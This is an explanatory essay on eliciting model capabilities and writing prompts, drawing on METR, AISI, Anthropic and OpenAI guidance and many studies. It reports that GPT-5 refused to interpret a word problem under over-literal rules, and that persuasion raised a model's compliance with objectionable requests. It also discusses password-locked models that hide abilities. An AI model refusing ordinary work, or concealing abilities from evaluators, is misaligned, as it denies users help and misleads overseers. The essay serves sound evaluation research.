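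A step that doesn't help rules out only one explanation. Solved examples made almost no difference here, but the model still needed room to reason.

Professional testers find scoring errors too. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that the scoring code rejected some correct answers because they contained newlines or spaces. METR found this by reading the transcripts of tasks where a model had done much worse than expected. The transcripts also showed that GPT-5 ended many runs by offering more help to a user who didn't exist. METR could not have learned from scores alone that the model had misunderstood its situation.

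METR's (2024) guidelines sort failures by how easily a tester could fix them. A "spurious" failure has little to do with ability, and a small fix removes it on nearly every kind of task. For example, a bug may cut off the instructions, or the model may submit its answer unchecked with most of its token budget left. Testers should correct such failures even in the final test, or count the run as a success. A "real" failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, has no obvious fix. Testers should try to fix these on practice tasks, but any in the final test count against the model. A "tradeoff" failure is one whose fix may cause trouble elsewhere. For example, a model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to hurry could lead to mistakes on other tasks.

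A failure caused by the model's habits probably doesn't show a missing ability if an attentive person with no special knowledge could spot and correct it, and the same mistake keeps occurring in the same direction. The 13 answers that were one day too high fit this description. If the wrong answers had been scattered above and below the right ones, poor arithmetic would have been a more likely cause.

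METR called these recommendations informed guesses and had not confirmed by experiment that the categories behave as expected. METR also notes that treating a real failure as spurious can make the model look more capable than it is, while missing an easy fix can make it look less capable.

The practice tasks need to be separate from the final test, because a tester who tries many setups will sometimes find one that looks better only by chance. Suppose 20 wordings all have a true accuracy of 50%, and a tester tries each on 100 questions. If the results are independent, the best wording will score about 59%. On new questions, it would score about 50%.

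In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tells researchers to establish a baseline, run a pilot study, fix egregious failures, and check that the model uses its tools properly. It also tells them to report attempts that didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat them. AISI describes elicitation as partly a craft and says that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. A setup that worked on last year's model is therefore a reasonable place to start, but if it fails on a new model, that is only weak evidence that the new model lacks the ability.

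A tester eventually has to decide whether the ability is missing. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines elicitation as a procedure that puts an upper bound on how well a model might perform. That standard is hard to meet because a score alone shows only that the model can do at least that well. Under METR's less demanding guidelines, testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and ideally another team then tries to do so. "The model can't do this" then means that competent people seriously tried and failed, so the claim depends on how hard they tried and what they had access to.

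### Repeated attempts

If a model has probability $p$ of solving a task on each independent attempt, the probability that it succeeds at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If a model has a 5% chance of success per attempt, the probability of at least one success in 20 attempts is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. A tester who tries once will usually see a failure, and even one who tries 20 times will see only failures 36% of the time. Twenty failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

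Evaluators often report pass@k, which *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* defines as the proportion of tasks that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. An average score isn't enough to calculate it. Suppose two models each average 5% on 100 tasks. One has a 5% chance on every task, so after 20 attempts at each it will have solved about 64 of them. The other always solves the same five tasks and never the rest, so it will still have solved five.

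A high pass@k shows ability but not reliability. At a 5% success rate, 19 out of 20 replies are wrong on average. This may not matter when software can check the replies and discard the wrong ones, as it often can for code by running tests. Someone asking for medical advice usually has no such check.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI study, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit several answers to each task and normally gave credit for the best one. When they counted only the first or last submission, in runs without feedback, scores fell on most of the benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models reached a correct answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Scores didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, because models kept their correct answers.

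Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a model succeeds by luck. A model that picks at random from four options has a 99.7% chance of getting a question right at least once in 20 attempts, so pass@20 is useless for multiple-choice tests. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from one of their benchmarks. When they compared which tasks different models could solve, they also counted a task as solved only if the model succeeded in at least two of five separate attempts.

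That rule works well when lucky guesses are rare. Guessing with a 1% chance of success on each attempt will satisfy it on about one task in 1,000, but guessing with a 25% chance will satisfy it on 37% of tasks. The rule also excludes weak abilities, since a model with a genuine 5% success rate would satisfy it only about 2% of the time.

It therefore helps to read the successful attempts as well as the failed ones. If the model's written steps lead to its answer, the success is less likely to be luck. The tester can also change the details of the task and see whether the model still succeeds. METR's guidelines treat very uneven results as a warning sign, such as scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on a ten-point task. Luck could cause this, but so could crashes or ambiguous instructions.

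### More computation and better tools

Inference compute is the computation a model uses while working on a task, as opposed to during training. Researchers often measure it in tokens. A test with a small token budget may stop a model before it finishes the task, which looks the same as a lack of ability.

McFadyen and colleagues measured this with six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model attempted every task ten times. In five attempts it was told whether its submissions were correct, and in the other five it was told only that they had been saved. When a conversation became too long, the model wrote a summary to replace the earlier parts. The table shows the average gain from raising the usual budget to a much larger one. Where published tests used a range of budgets, the gain is measured from the largest.

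| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

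The two large gains are uncertain, with margins of 10.4 and 11.0 points, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 tasks. But the pattern is a reason to be careful with low scores from small budgets. Newer models usually did better with large budgets and solved harder tasks, so a small fixed budget can also hide progress from one model to the next. On a separate set of hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving near the limit of 50 million tokens.

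How a test divides its budget also matters. On Humanity's Last Exam, one long attempt solved 41.7% of the questions on average, while ten shorter attempts with the same total budget solved 60.6% at least once. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse when the researchers divided the budget, presumably because the shorter attempts ended too soon. A tester whose model fails with one long attempt or many short ones might therefore try the other approach.

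Feedback can make the results harder to interpret because it gives the model new information. Allowing repeated submissions on Humanity's Last Exam added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it wasn't. The larger gain is realistic for programming, where people can run tests, but it overstates what a model could do alone on a question that nobody can check.

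A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, organises its work and lets it take repeated actions. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds across five models on 139 tasks that involve searching the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. One let the model alternate between thinking and acting, another had it write a plan and then carry it out, and the third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. Each combination of scaffold and model got three attempts per task.

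With Claude Opus 4.7, the best scaffold beat the worst by 14 percentage points on the harder tasks when Starace counted crashed runs as wrong. When he excluded runs affected by a known software bug, the gap doubled to 28 points, because the bug had mostly affected the two scaffolds that did better. On the easier tasks, the same correction reduced the gap from 13 points to 3. Opus gained more from the structured scaffolds on the harder tasks than Anthropic's smaller models did, although Starace had predicted that the most capable models would depend less on their scaffolds.

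Some of the 28-point difference may come from the tools rather than from how the scaffold organised the work, because the simplest scaffold had a different set of tools from the other two. Excluding runs can also distort a comparison if their questions were harder or easier than average. Reasoning was off for every model, so the differences might be smaller or larger in normal use.

METR's comparison of Claude Code and Codex is evidence against assuming that a more elaborate scaffold will help. Anthropic and OpenAI developed these scaffolds for their own models, but METR found no significant improvement over its general-purpose ones. METR repeatedly resampled its results to estimate the uncertainty. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat the simple scaffold in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its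 result. METR notes that people mostly use these products interactively, while its test tasks ran without human input.

Scaffolds have made a large difference in the past. Starace cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on the software test SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with much more. That model is now several generations old, so the gap is weak evidence about current ones. Tools are most likely to help when transcripts of failed attempts show that the model needed something it couldn't get, such as a web page or the output of a program.

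### When elicitation becomes teaching

Fine-tuning can create an ability as well as bring out an existing one, so success after fine-tuning doesn't show that the original model could already do the task.

Researchers can test elicitation methods on password-locked models, which they train to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password, as Greenblatt and colleagues did in 2024. Because they know the ability is there, they can tell whether a method brings it out without the password. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared several methods on such models, and fine-tuning worked best. METR suggests running a full evaluation on a password-locked model, since a good procedure should give the same final score with or without the lock. But a deliberate lock may be easier or harder to undo than an ordinary failure, so these results don't show how much ability is hidden in other models.

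With an ordinary model, the tester has to consider what the training could have taught it. Suppose a model fails to read Morse code, and a tester fine-tunes it on 30 short messages that use only 15 letters. If it can then read messages containing the other 11 letters, it must have known those letters already, because nothing in the examples reveals their codes. If it can read only the 15 letters, it probably learned them from the training. The tester could also give the same training to a model known to lack the ability. If that model improves just as much, the first model probably learned the ability from the examples too.

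METR's guidelines similarly call a failure spurious if a relatively small amount of training data can fix it and the fix carries over to almost all other tasks. Thirty examples that get a model to stop refusing across many subjects probably changed its behaviour without adding much knowledge, whereas thousands of examples that help with only one subject are more likely to have taught it something.

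A prompt can also supply knowledge that the model lacks. METR counts a failure as spurious if the model lacked generally useful information, such as the current date or how its tools work, and as real if the model needed a hint about one particular task. Telling a model how to open a file removes an obstacle, but a prompt that identifies the line containing a bug does part of the task for the model.

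One unclear case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero's large improvement on AIME, which came from training that rewarded correct answers and provided no worked solutions. The base model could already solve some of the problems, so training may mainly have made its existing methods more reliable, or it may have produced new ones. A tester could give the base model hundreds of attempts at each problem. If it occasionally solved the problems that the trained model solves regularly, that would suggest that training mainly brought out an existing ability. The tester would also have to read the working, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 500 random guesses would include the right one about 39% of the time.

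The distinction also depends on the purpose of the test. Someone choosing a model for a product may care only about how much effort it takes to get it working. Someone assessing whether criminals could misuse a model has to consider what they could add to it, including further training if they can obtain its weights. Under METR's guidelines, evaluators estimate what a model could do with a plausible amount of further improvement, so a dangerous skill that the model could easily be taught matters almost as much as one it already has.

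### Failures in published research

Readers of published research can't usually rerun the tests, so they must judge a reported failure from the paper's description. In many papers, the models are old and the description is incomplete. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in areas such as medicine, law and education. They used a capability index from the research group Epoch AI to compare the best model in each paper with the best one available at the time of the tests.

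The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about 4 points a year. Most papers didn't give a testing date, so the researchers generally assumed one 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The assumed dates may make the gap look larger than it is, or researchers who report their dates may tend to use newer models.

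The audit's findings about missing details don't depend on those dates. Only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was on or off. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than the models tested. For example, a paper might test GPT-4o mini with one plain prompt and no tools, then report that language models fail at clinical diagnosis.

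Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the studies with newer models, so they don't know how many conclusions would change. Of the 3,868 papers from 2026 in their sample, 185 tested nothing newer than GPT-3.5, as far as the audit could tell. A failure in one of those papers is very weak evidence about current models. A success is more useful because it shows that even a much older model could do the task.

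## Choosing instructions, examples and room to reason

Even after testing shows that a model can do a task, someone has to write a prompt that gets it to do so. Much of the usual advice is based on models that are now several generations old. Some additions to a prompt supply information, such as who will read the answer or what a category means. Others try to change how the model approaches the task, such as by telling it to think step by step or act as an expert. On current models, the evidence mostly favours supplying information.

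### Goals and reasons

Every prompt leaves something out. According to Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), Claude fills such gaps with its best guess about what the user wants. Someone who asks for a summary of a lease might be a tenant who wants to get out of it or a buyer who wants to know how much rent the building brings in. A summary that suits one of them could be useless to the other, and a few words about the purpose would show Claude which one to write.

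Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide that covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, recommends showing the prompt to a colleague who knows little about the task. If the colleague would be confused, the model probably will be too. The guide also recommends giving reasons for instructions. For example, a prompt that forbids ellipses can explain that a text-to-speech engine will read the reply aloud and can't pronounce them. A reason can cover cases the rule leaves out, since the speech engine is also a reason to avoid tables and emoji.

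Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* has a template for stating the larger task, who it is for and what the result will let them do. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* recommends stating the outcome and which decisions need the user's input. Neither company gives figures for how much this helps, so the advice rests on each company's experience with its own models.

### Definitions and examples

*Much Ado about Prompting* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2026) used more specialised information as prompts, namely three codebooks, the manuals that researchers write for people who sort texts into categories. One codebook separates promises from empty talk in the chat messages of an economics game. The other two grade messages by how many steps ahead a player is thinking about the other players. An answer counted as correct if it matched a label that two human annotators had independently chosen.

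The table shows GPT 5.4's accuracy in per cent. Some figures are the researchers' starting scores plus the gains they report.

| Prompt | Promises | Strategy (voting game) | Strategy (coordination games) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line definitions | 73.2 | 47.4 | 49.6 |
| One-line definitions, high reasoning effort | 82.7 | 35.9 | 69.3 |
| Full codebook text | 74.2 | 81.3 | 81.0 |
| Full codebook text, high reasoning effort | 73.0 | 82.5 | 81.0 |
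| One-line definitions and examples | 89.8 | 84.8 | 70.0 |
| Full codebook text and examples | 88.2 | 84.0 | 81.7 |

The full text made a large difference to the strategy tasks and almost none to promises. Çelebi and Penczynski attribute this to the fact that people write about promises all the time, so the model already has the concept, while the strategic levels are a technical scheme that the prompt has to explain. A one-line instruction to grade a message from 0 to 3 doesn't explain what the numbers mean. More reasoning didn't make up for this, and on the voting game it lowered the score by 11.5 points. Without an explanation of the scheme, the model may reason its way to a different one.

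Examples still added 14 to 17 points on the promise task, so it wasn't purely a matter of recognition. GPT 5.4 presumably had the concept of a promise but not the boundary these annotators used, and 21 labelled messages conveyed that boundary better than the written definitions did. On the voting game, 13 examples worked about as well as the full text, and using both brought no further gain. The codebook for the coordination games has only five examples for six levels, and adding the full text to those examples gained another 11.6 points. Examples are a good substitute for a definition when there are enough to cover every category.

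With the full category definitions in the prompt, GPT 5.4 gained little from a description of the game or the theory behind the levels, and the smaller models did best with little or no such background. All these scores may be higher than a researcher would see in practice, because the test left out every message on which the annotators disagreed.

Examples are useful when the writer wants replies that resemble them, and get in the way when the model could find a better approach alone. Anthropic's general guide calls examples one of the most reliable ways to control the format, tone and structure of a reply, and recommends varying them so that the model doesn't pick up an accidental pattern. But in its July 2026 article on context, Anthropic found that examples of how to use a tool restrict its newest models to a narrow range of approaches. It now prefers to design the tool so that the options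 are self-explanatory.

### Roles

A role such as "You are an experienced tax lawyer" might work by making the model's text more like a lawyer's, much as persona vectors shift its character. Knowledge at Wharton describes a test in which expert roles did not consistently improve six models' accuracy on graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law, and sometimes reduced it.

Çelebi and Penczynski tried giving models roles, such as a behavioural economist with expertise in strategic reasoning. When the prompt included the full codebook text, the role alone made no significant difference to any of the four models. But a sentence naming the kind of game helped GPT 5.4 by about three points on two of the tasks. The useful part of a role may therefore be the hint it gives about the subject, which the prompt writer could state directly.

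Anthropic still recommends giving a model a role to focus its behaviour and tone, and its guide says that even one sentence makes a difference. Multiple-choice tests can't detect such changes in behaviour and tone. A role is a reasonable way to get a reply that sounds like a patient teacher, but there is little reason to expect the reply to be more accurate.

### Writing out the steps

Asking for reasoning was once one of the most valuable changes a person could make to a prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) tested prompts with examples that showed the working as well as the answer. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Google's PaLM model with 540 billion weights got 56.9% right, against 17.9% when the examples showed only answers. Later that year, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al.) reported a similar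 effect from adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt without examples. An instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 went from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, and from 17.7% to 78.7% on an easier set called MultiArith.

The steps help because a transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token. Suppose a train has 14 carriages with 36 seats each, passengers occupy 129 seats, and the question is how many are free. A model that answers immediately has to multiply and subtract before it writes its first token. If it first writes "14 × 36 = 504", the 504 becomes part of the context and only the subtraction remains. If $x$ is the question, $z$ the working and $y$ the answer, then

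$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z).$$

A model is likely to reach the right answer if it tends to write good intermediate steps and can get from them to the answer. Bad steps make the right answer less likely. For example, an early multiplication error leads to a wrong total.

Controls in both papers support this explanation. Wei and colleagues replaced the steps with a row of dots, which gave the model extra tokens but no reasoning to build on, and the gain disappeared. It also disappeared when the steps came after the answer, so the examples weren't just reminding the model of relevant facts. Kojima and colleagues replaced "Let's think step by step" with irrelevant sentences, which didn't help. But Sprague and colleagues, in *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), found that most of the method's benefit is in mathematics and symbolic logic.

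### Models that reason without being asked

Reasoning models learn in training to write such steps, so asking for them adds less. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a 2025 Wharton Generative AI Labs report by Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, tested eight models on 198 graduate-level science questions, running each question 25 times per condition. Asking for steps slightly raised the average score of models without built-in reasoning, but also made them miss some questions they would otherwise have got right. Reasoning models gained little or nothing and took longer to answer.

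Choosing the right control is harder with these models. Many of them wrote out some working even when the prompt didn't mention it, so a prompt with no instruction to reason could still produce reasoning. To measure how much reasoning helps, a tester has to turn it off or tell the model to give only its answer.

More elaborate instructions may even become a disadvantage as models improve. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) compared three prompts on GSM8K. The bare prompt contained only the problem. The step-by-step prompt added instructions to reason first and state the answer clearly. The rule-based prompt called the model "a pure mathematical reasoning engine", required every intermediate calculation and prohibited outside common sense. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

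| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini (100 questions) | GPT-4o (100 questions) | GPT-5 (100 questions) | GPT-5 (1,317 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 86 | 88 | 97 | 94.00 |
| Step-by-step | 91 | 93 | 99 | 96.36 |
| Rule-based | 93 | 97 | 97 | 94.00 |

Khan argues that the rules kept GPT-4o from making unwarranted assumptions, but that GPT-5 followed them too literally. In one case, GPT-5 refused to interpret "at the same price" because the rules didn't allow it to use common sense.

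The evidence for this reversal is stronger for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o. GPT-4o got four more questions right with the rules. Even if the two prompts gave different results only on those four, chance would produce such a one-sided split one time in eight. GPT-5's loss of 31 questions on the full set is much less likely to be luck. But the rules only brought GPT-5 back to its score with the bare prompt, so they cancelled the benefit of the step-by-step request without making the model worse than it was by default. Some of that benefit may also have come from the answer format, because the bare prompt didn't ask for a clearly stated answer, and when the scoring program couldn't find one, it took the last number in the reply.

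Anthropic's general guide and OpenAI's guide for GPT-5.4 both treat asking the model to reason step by step as a fallback for when its built-in reasoning is off. Anthropic's guide adds that a general instruction such as "think thoroughly" often works better than a detailed plan. Asking Claude Fable 5 to reproduce its reasoning in the reply can trigger a refusal. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, developers who use that model's most thorough mode don't need to tell it to think harder.

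The setting that controls how much a model reasons is usually called effort. OpenAI suggests starting GPT-6.2 at medium, while Anthropic suggests high as the default for Claude Fable 5 and lower levels for routine work. Instructions in the prompt can't always override the setting. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.2 at medium effort or above, telling the model to answer directly didn't stop it from thinking.

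More effort helps most when a problem takes a lot of working out. For example, McFadyen and colleagues' large gains on expert questions and advanced mathematics came from bigger token budgets. But in the codebook study, none of the increases in GPT 5.4's effort from low to extra high significantly improved its results. Length is also a poor sign of quality. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested several models on graduate-level science questions. On medium-difficulty questions, the full-size DeepSeek-R1 averaged 10,900 tokens of thinking when it was right and 16,000 when it was wrong. On hard questions, it averaged 17,900 in both cases. The longer thinking may not have caused the errors, because a model probably thinks longer about questions it finds difficult.

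### Shorter system prompts

OpenAI reports that leaner system prompts improved GPT-5.6's scores on a sample of internal coding tests by roughly 10 to 15%. They also reduced the number of tokens by 41 to 66% and the cost by 33 to 67%. The company calls the figures "directional" and doesn't give the number of runs or the prompts it compared. It advises starting with a prompt that works, removing one group of instructions, examples or tools, and rerunning the same tests.

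Anthropic removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt and found no measurable loss. This result is weaker in one way, because it found no improvement either. Its strength also depends on how small a loss the tests could detect. If a model solved 80% of 500 tasks before the change and was tested on a separate set of 500 afterwards, chance could hide a loss of almost five percentage points. Running the same tasks both times would narrow this margin, but Anthropic published no scores.

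Shorter instructions can work better than longer ones. One of the deleted passages in the old system prompt told Claude to write no comments in code by default, and never more than one short line. Anthropic added this rule because older models often wrote incorrect comments, but it was wrong for users who wanted documentation and for code that needed a long explanation. Anthropic also found that its own prompts, users' files and users' requests sometimes contradicted one another about comments. The shorter replacement, which gives the right result in more cases, tells the model to match the style of the surrounding code, including how many comments it has.

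These findings are compatible with the codebook study. The codebook gave GPT 5.4 the researchers' definition of a strategic level, which the model couldn't have worked out itself, while much of what Anthropic deleted was guidance for Claude on decisions that newer models make well without it. Length alone wasn't the problem in the codebook study either, since adding irrelevant text had no significant effect on GPT 5.4. A coding agent may be more vulnerable because conflicting or repeated instructions have many chances to affect its work over a long session.

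The companies still use some long prompts. OpenAI's guide for GPT-6.2 doesn't repeat the figures for lean prompts, and some of its sample instructions run to several paragraphs. But it advises developers to reconsider old instructions such as "be concise", because the model is already more concise than its predecessors. Anthropic likewise warns that instructions written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Claude Fable 5 and can make its output worse.

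### Rudeness, threats and banned words

Some popular prompting tricks give the model neither information nor a method. Dobariya and Kumar's *Mind Your Tone* (2025) made news by suggesting that rude prompts work better. GPT-4o answered 84.8% of 50 multiple-choice questions correctly with very rude prompts and 80.8% with very polite ones, a difference of two questions. In a follow-up, also called *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) tested the model on 50 questions again, and the corresponding scores were 82.6% and 82.2%.

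They also tested GPT-4o and GPT-5-nano on 570 questions with seven tones, from flattery to threats. Both models did best on the control, which was the question with no prefix. Other researchers have also failed to find a benefit from rudeness. *Does Tone Change the Answer* (2025) covers GPT, Gemini and Llama models, which did better with neutral or very polite prompts than with very rude ones in 27 of 36 comparisons.

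The models in the follow-up had to reply with a single letter. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026) used 570 questions drawn in the same way and asked for step-by-step answers. The table gives the range of accuracy across the seven tones, in per cent.

| Model | Letter only | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.3–81.3 | 87.8–89.0 |
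| GPT-5-nano | 71.2–82.4 | 86.2–87.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4–90.7 | 87.7–90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5–73.0 | 85.3–88.3 |

Writing out the steps helped three of the models more than any tone did. It also removed most of the effect of tone in the two models most sensitive to it. Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't improve, perhaps because it had been reasoning privately before giving its one-letter answers in the earlier experiment, and the later one prevented this private reasoning. The two experiments also used different prefixes, so the comparison is only approximate.

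Tone seemed to have a larger effect on the length of the replies, with a difference of up to 44.3% between the longest and shortest averages. But the rude prefix included an instruction not to give extra text, and the neutral one included an instruction to answer with a single letter. Those instructions might account for much of the difference. A better test would insult the model without mentioning length, and also ask the question with no prefix.

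Offers of money and threats don't seem to help either. Meincke and colleagues tested both in another Wharton report from 2025, *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, and found no significant effect on two sets of difficult questions. Social pressure can still affect whether a model complies with a request. In a separate experiment by Wharton Generative AI Labs, persuasion techniques raised GPT-4o-mini's compliance with objectionable requests from 33.3% to 72.0%.

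*Trivial Vocabulary Bans Improve LLM Reasoning More Than Deep Linguistic Constraints* (Jehu-Appiah, 2026) tests a theory that forbidding the verb "to be" would force a model to spell out its reasoning. Instead of writing "the cause is X", the model would have to say what X does. For comparison, Jehu-Appiah added a ban on 20 filler words such as "very" and "just", which shouldn't affect reasoning. Six models answered 130 questions under five conditions.

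The filler-word ban raised accuracy from 83.0% to 89.0%, the largest gain in the study. A ban on "to have" raised it by 5.0 points, a list of questions about assumptions and alternatives by 4.2, and the ban on "to be" by 3.7. This counts heavily against the theory, because the filler-word ban was meant to have no effect, yet it raised accuracy more than the condition the theory favoured. The models got the instruction to think step by step in all five conditions, including the control, so it can't explain the gains.

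It is less clear what explains the results. Jehu-Appiah suggests that any constraint disrupts fluent but shallow habits of writing. But the filler-word ban, which was meant to be an inert comparison, had an effect, and the control prompt was shorter than the others and asked for "clear, natural English". Banning words that the models would never have used, in a prompt of the same length, would help separate the effect of the constraint from that of having more instructions.

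The results also varied between models. GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with every ban, while Claude Sonnet 4 improved with all four changes, but least with the filler-word ban. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an unusually low control score of 58.8%, possibly because a limit of 2,048 tokens cut off many replies. Without Gemini, the overall gain from the filler-word ban, counting only replies that obeyed it, is still 5.7 points, down from 6.7. The effect therefore seems real for some of these models, but their makers have since released newer ones, so a ban on words like "very" is worth testing on the intended task first.

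### Searching for prompts automatically

A program can also try out wordings. *Simplicity Goes Far* (2026) defines the problem as finding the prompt with the highest average score within a limited number of trials. In simplified form, if $\pi$ is the prompt, $x$ an input, $m$ the information needed to score it, $\Phi$ the system's output and $\mu$ a score between 0 and 1, the aim is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,m)}\big[\mu(\Phi(x;\pi),\, m)\big].$$

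Nobody can try every possible prompt, so many methods use a second language model to propose changes. In *TextResNet* (2026), the second model receives the current prompt and a batch of the first model's failures, with notes on each input and what the first model should have done. Its instructions are to look for patterns across the batch and rewrite the prompt to work on future inputs too. The program can then test the new prompt and repeat the process.

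A search can pick a prompt that scored best only because it was lucky on the test cases, as could the tester who tried 20 equally good wordings. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) points out that existing tools use the best-scoring candidate without comparing it with the original prompt on the same questions. In the paper's tests of leading reasoning models, the search produced no significant gain in accuracy, and six search methods tied on 190 very hard problems.

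They argue that searching for a better prompt can help when the model fails because of how the prompt sets up the work, but not when it lacks the knowledge or has too few tokens to finish. If a model doesn't know a chemical's boiling point, no rewording will supply it, and a search tool would help more. Çelebi and Penczynski cite a similar finding, that automatic optimisation has about an even chance of helping on tasks where the model's default behaviour is already suitable. Optimisation makes most sense when a program can easily score the answers, there are plenty of test cases, and the failures follow a pattern that an instruction could fix.

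### One prompt, revised

Suppose a housing association wants to sort emails from tenants, and an employee writes this prompt:

> You are a world-class property manager. This is CRITICAL. Think step by step. Is this email urgent?

The question needs fixing first, because "urgent" could mean many things and the answer could take any form. The employee instead asks the model to label each email "tonight", "this week" or "no repair", which the association's software can read.

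The employee then explains that "tonight" sends a repair worker out immediately, so the label is for problems that could injure someone or damage the building before morning. Given this reason, the model can label a loose roof tile above a front door, although nobody listed that problem.

The association also has its own rule that broken heating counts as "tonight" only if someone in the home is over 70 or under two. The model has to learn this from the prompt, as with the strategic levels in the codebooks.

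The employee then tries the prompt on 100 emails that a colleague has already labelled. The model often chooses "this week" when a tenant describes a leak at length and mentions at the end that a neighbour has fixed it. Four short examples that cover all three labels, including one of a solved problem, show the distinction more easily than another rule would.

The employee then removes the old instructions one at a time and reruns the same emails. Removing the role doesn't change accuracy. After "This is CRITICAL" is removed too, the model sends out fewer workers who aren't needed. Anthropic describes a similar problem with some of its models, which overuse a tool when the instruction to use it is in capital letters. Since this is a reasoning model, the employee also deletes "Think step by step" and compares low and medium effort. Low effort does equally well and costs less. If the model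 had no built-in reasoning, it would be worth keeping "Think step by step" and asking for the label on the last line.

The result, without the four examples, is:

> Label this email from a tenant "tonight", "this week" or "no repair". Reply with the label only. We send a repair worker out immediately for "tonight", so use it when waiting until morning could injure someone or damage the building. Broken heating counts as "tonight" only if someone in the home is over 70 or under two.

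The employee has chosen between several versions using the same 100 emails, so the winner's score is probably a little too high. A fairer test would compare the original and final prompts on 100 new emails, after adding the three labels to the original prompt so the software can score its answers.

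## How a prompt suppresses an ability the model has

Other text in the context can stop a model from doing something it can do. A discarded number, a few misspelt words or an earlier wrong answer may be enough. To check, a tester can give the model the task alone in a new conversation. If the model now succeeds, the tester can add the other text back piece by piece to find which part caused the failure.

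### Irrelevant and rejected facts

The mere presence of irrelevant text does little harm. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added filler such as "um" to 500 school maths problems, and the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell only from 69.4% to 68.6%. Neutral padding words lowered it to 66.2%.

Facts that could play a part in the answer do more harm. In one problem from *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a chef buys 4 bags of onions at $75 a bag. Another version of the message adds a suggestion of 2 bags and then an instruction to ignore it, so the answer is still $300. Adding a rejected suggestion like this lowered the average accuracy of eight models from 91.7% to 84.2% across 414 tasks in maths, code, database queries and tool use.

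Older, smaller models account for most of that loss. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B each lost about 20 points, Claude Sonnet 5 about 2, and Gemini 3.7 Flash less than 1. GPT-5.6 Luna lost about 6, but the limit of 1,000 tokens per reply, including reasoning, may have cut some replies short.

The rejected number is still in the context, and it fits the same place in the calculation as the right one. If the model answers $150, it has probably used the 2. Editing the original request instead of adding a correction helps. When the user did want the change, models scored 90.9% if the task stated only the new value and 85.1% if the message gave the old value and then replaced it.

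### Misspellings and altered numbers

Zhu and colleagues also added typos to 10% of the words in a prompt, either by replacing one character with one from a neighbouring key or by swapping two adjacent characters. On school maths problems, Qwen3.5 9B's score fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with replacements and to 56.9% with swaps.

As in Liu and Chu's experiments, a misspelt word breaks into unusual tokens. These tokens carry the wrong content and draw attention away from the rest of the prompt. The researchers repaired the two problems inside four models, both separately and together. Restoring only the original attention pattern made three models significantly worse, because they attended closely to the wrong tokens. Restoring only the content clearly helped one model. Restoring both recovered 45 to 71% of the lost accuracy in three of the four.

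Part of the loss in maths comes from swaps that change the problem, rather than from a suppressed ability. Swapping characters can turn 24 into 42, which changes the answer, and no model can recover the original number if it appears nowhere else in the prompt. When a swap affected a number, models failed 77% of the problems they had previously solved, compared with 33% when it didn't.

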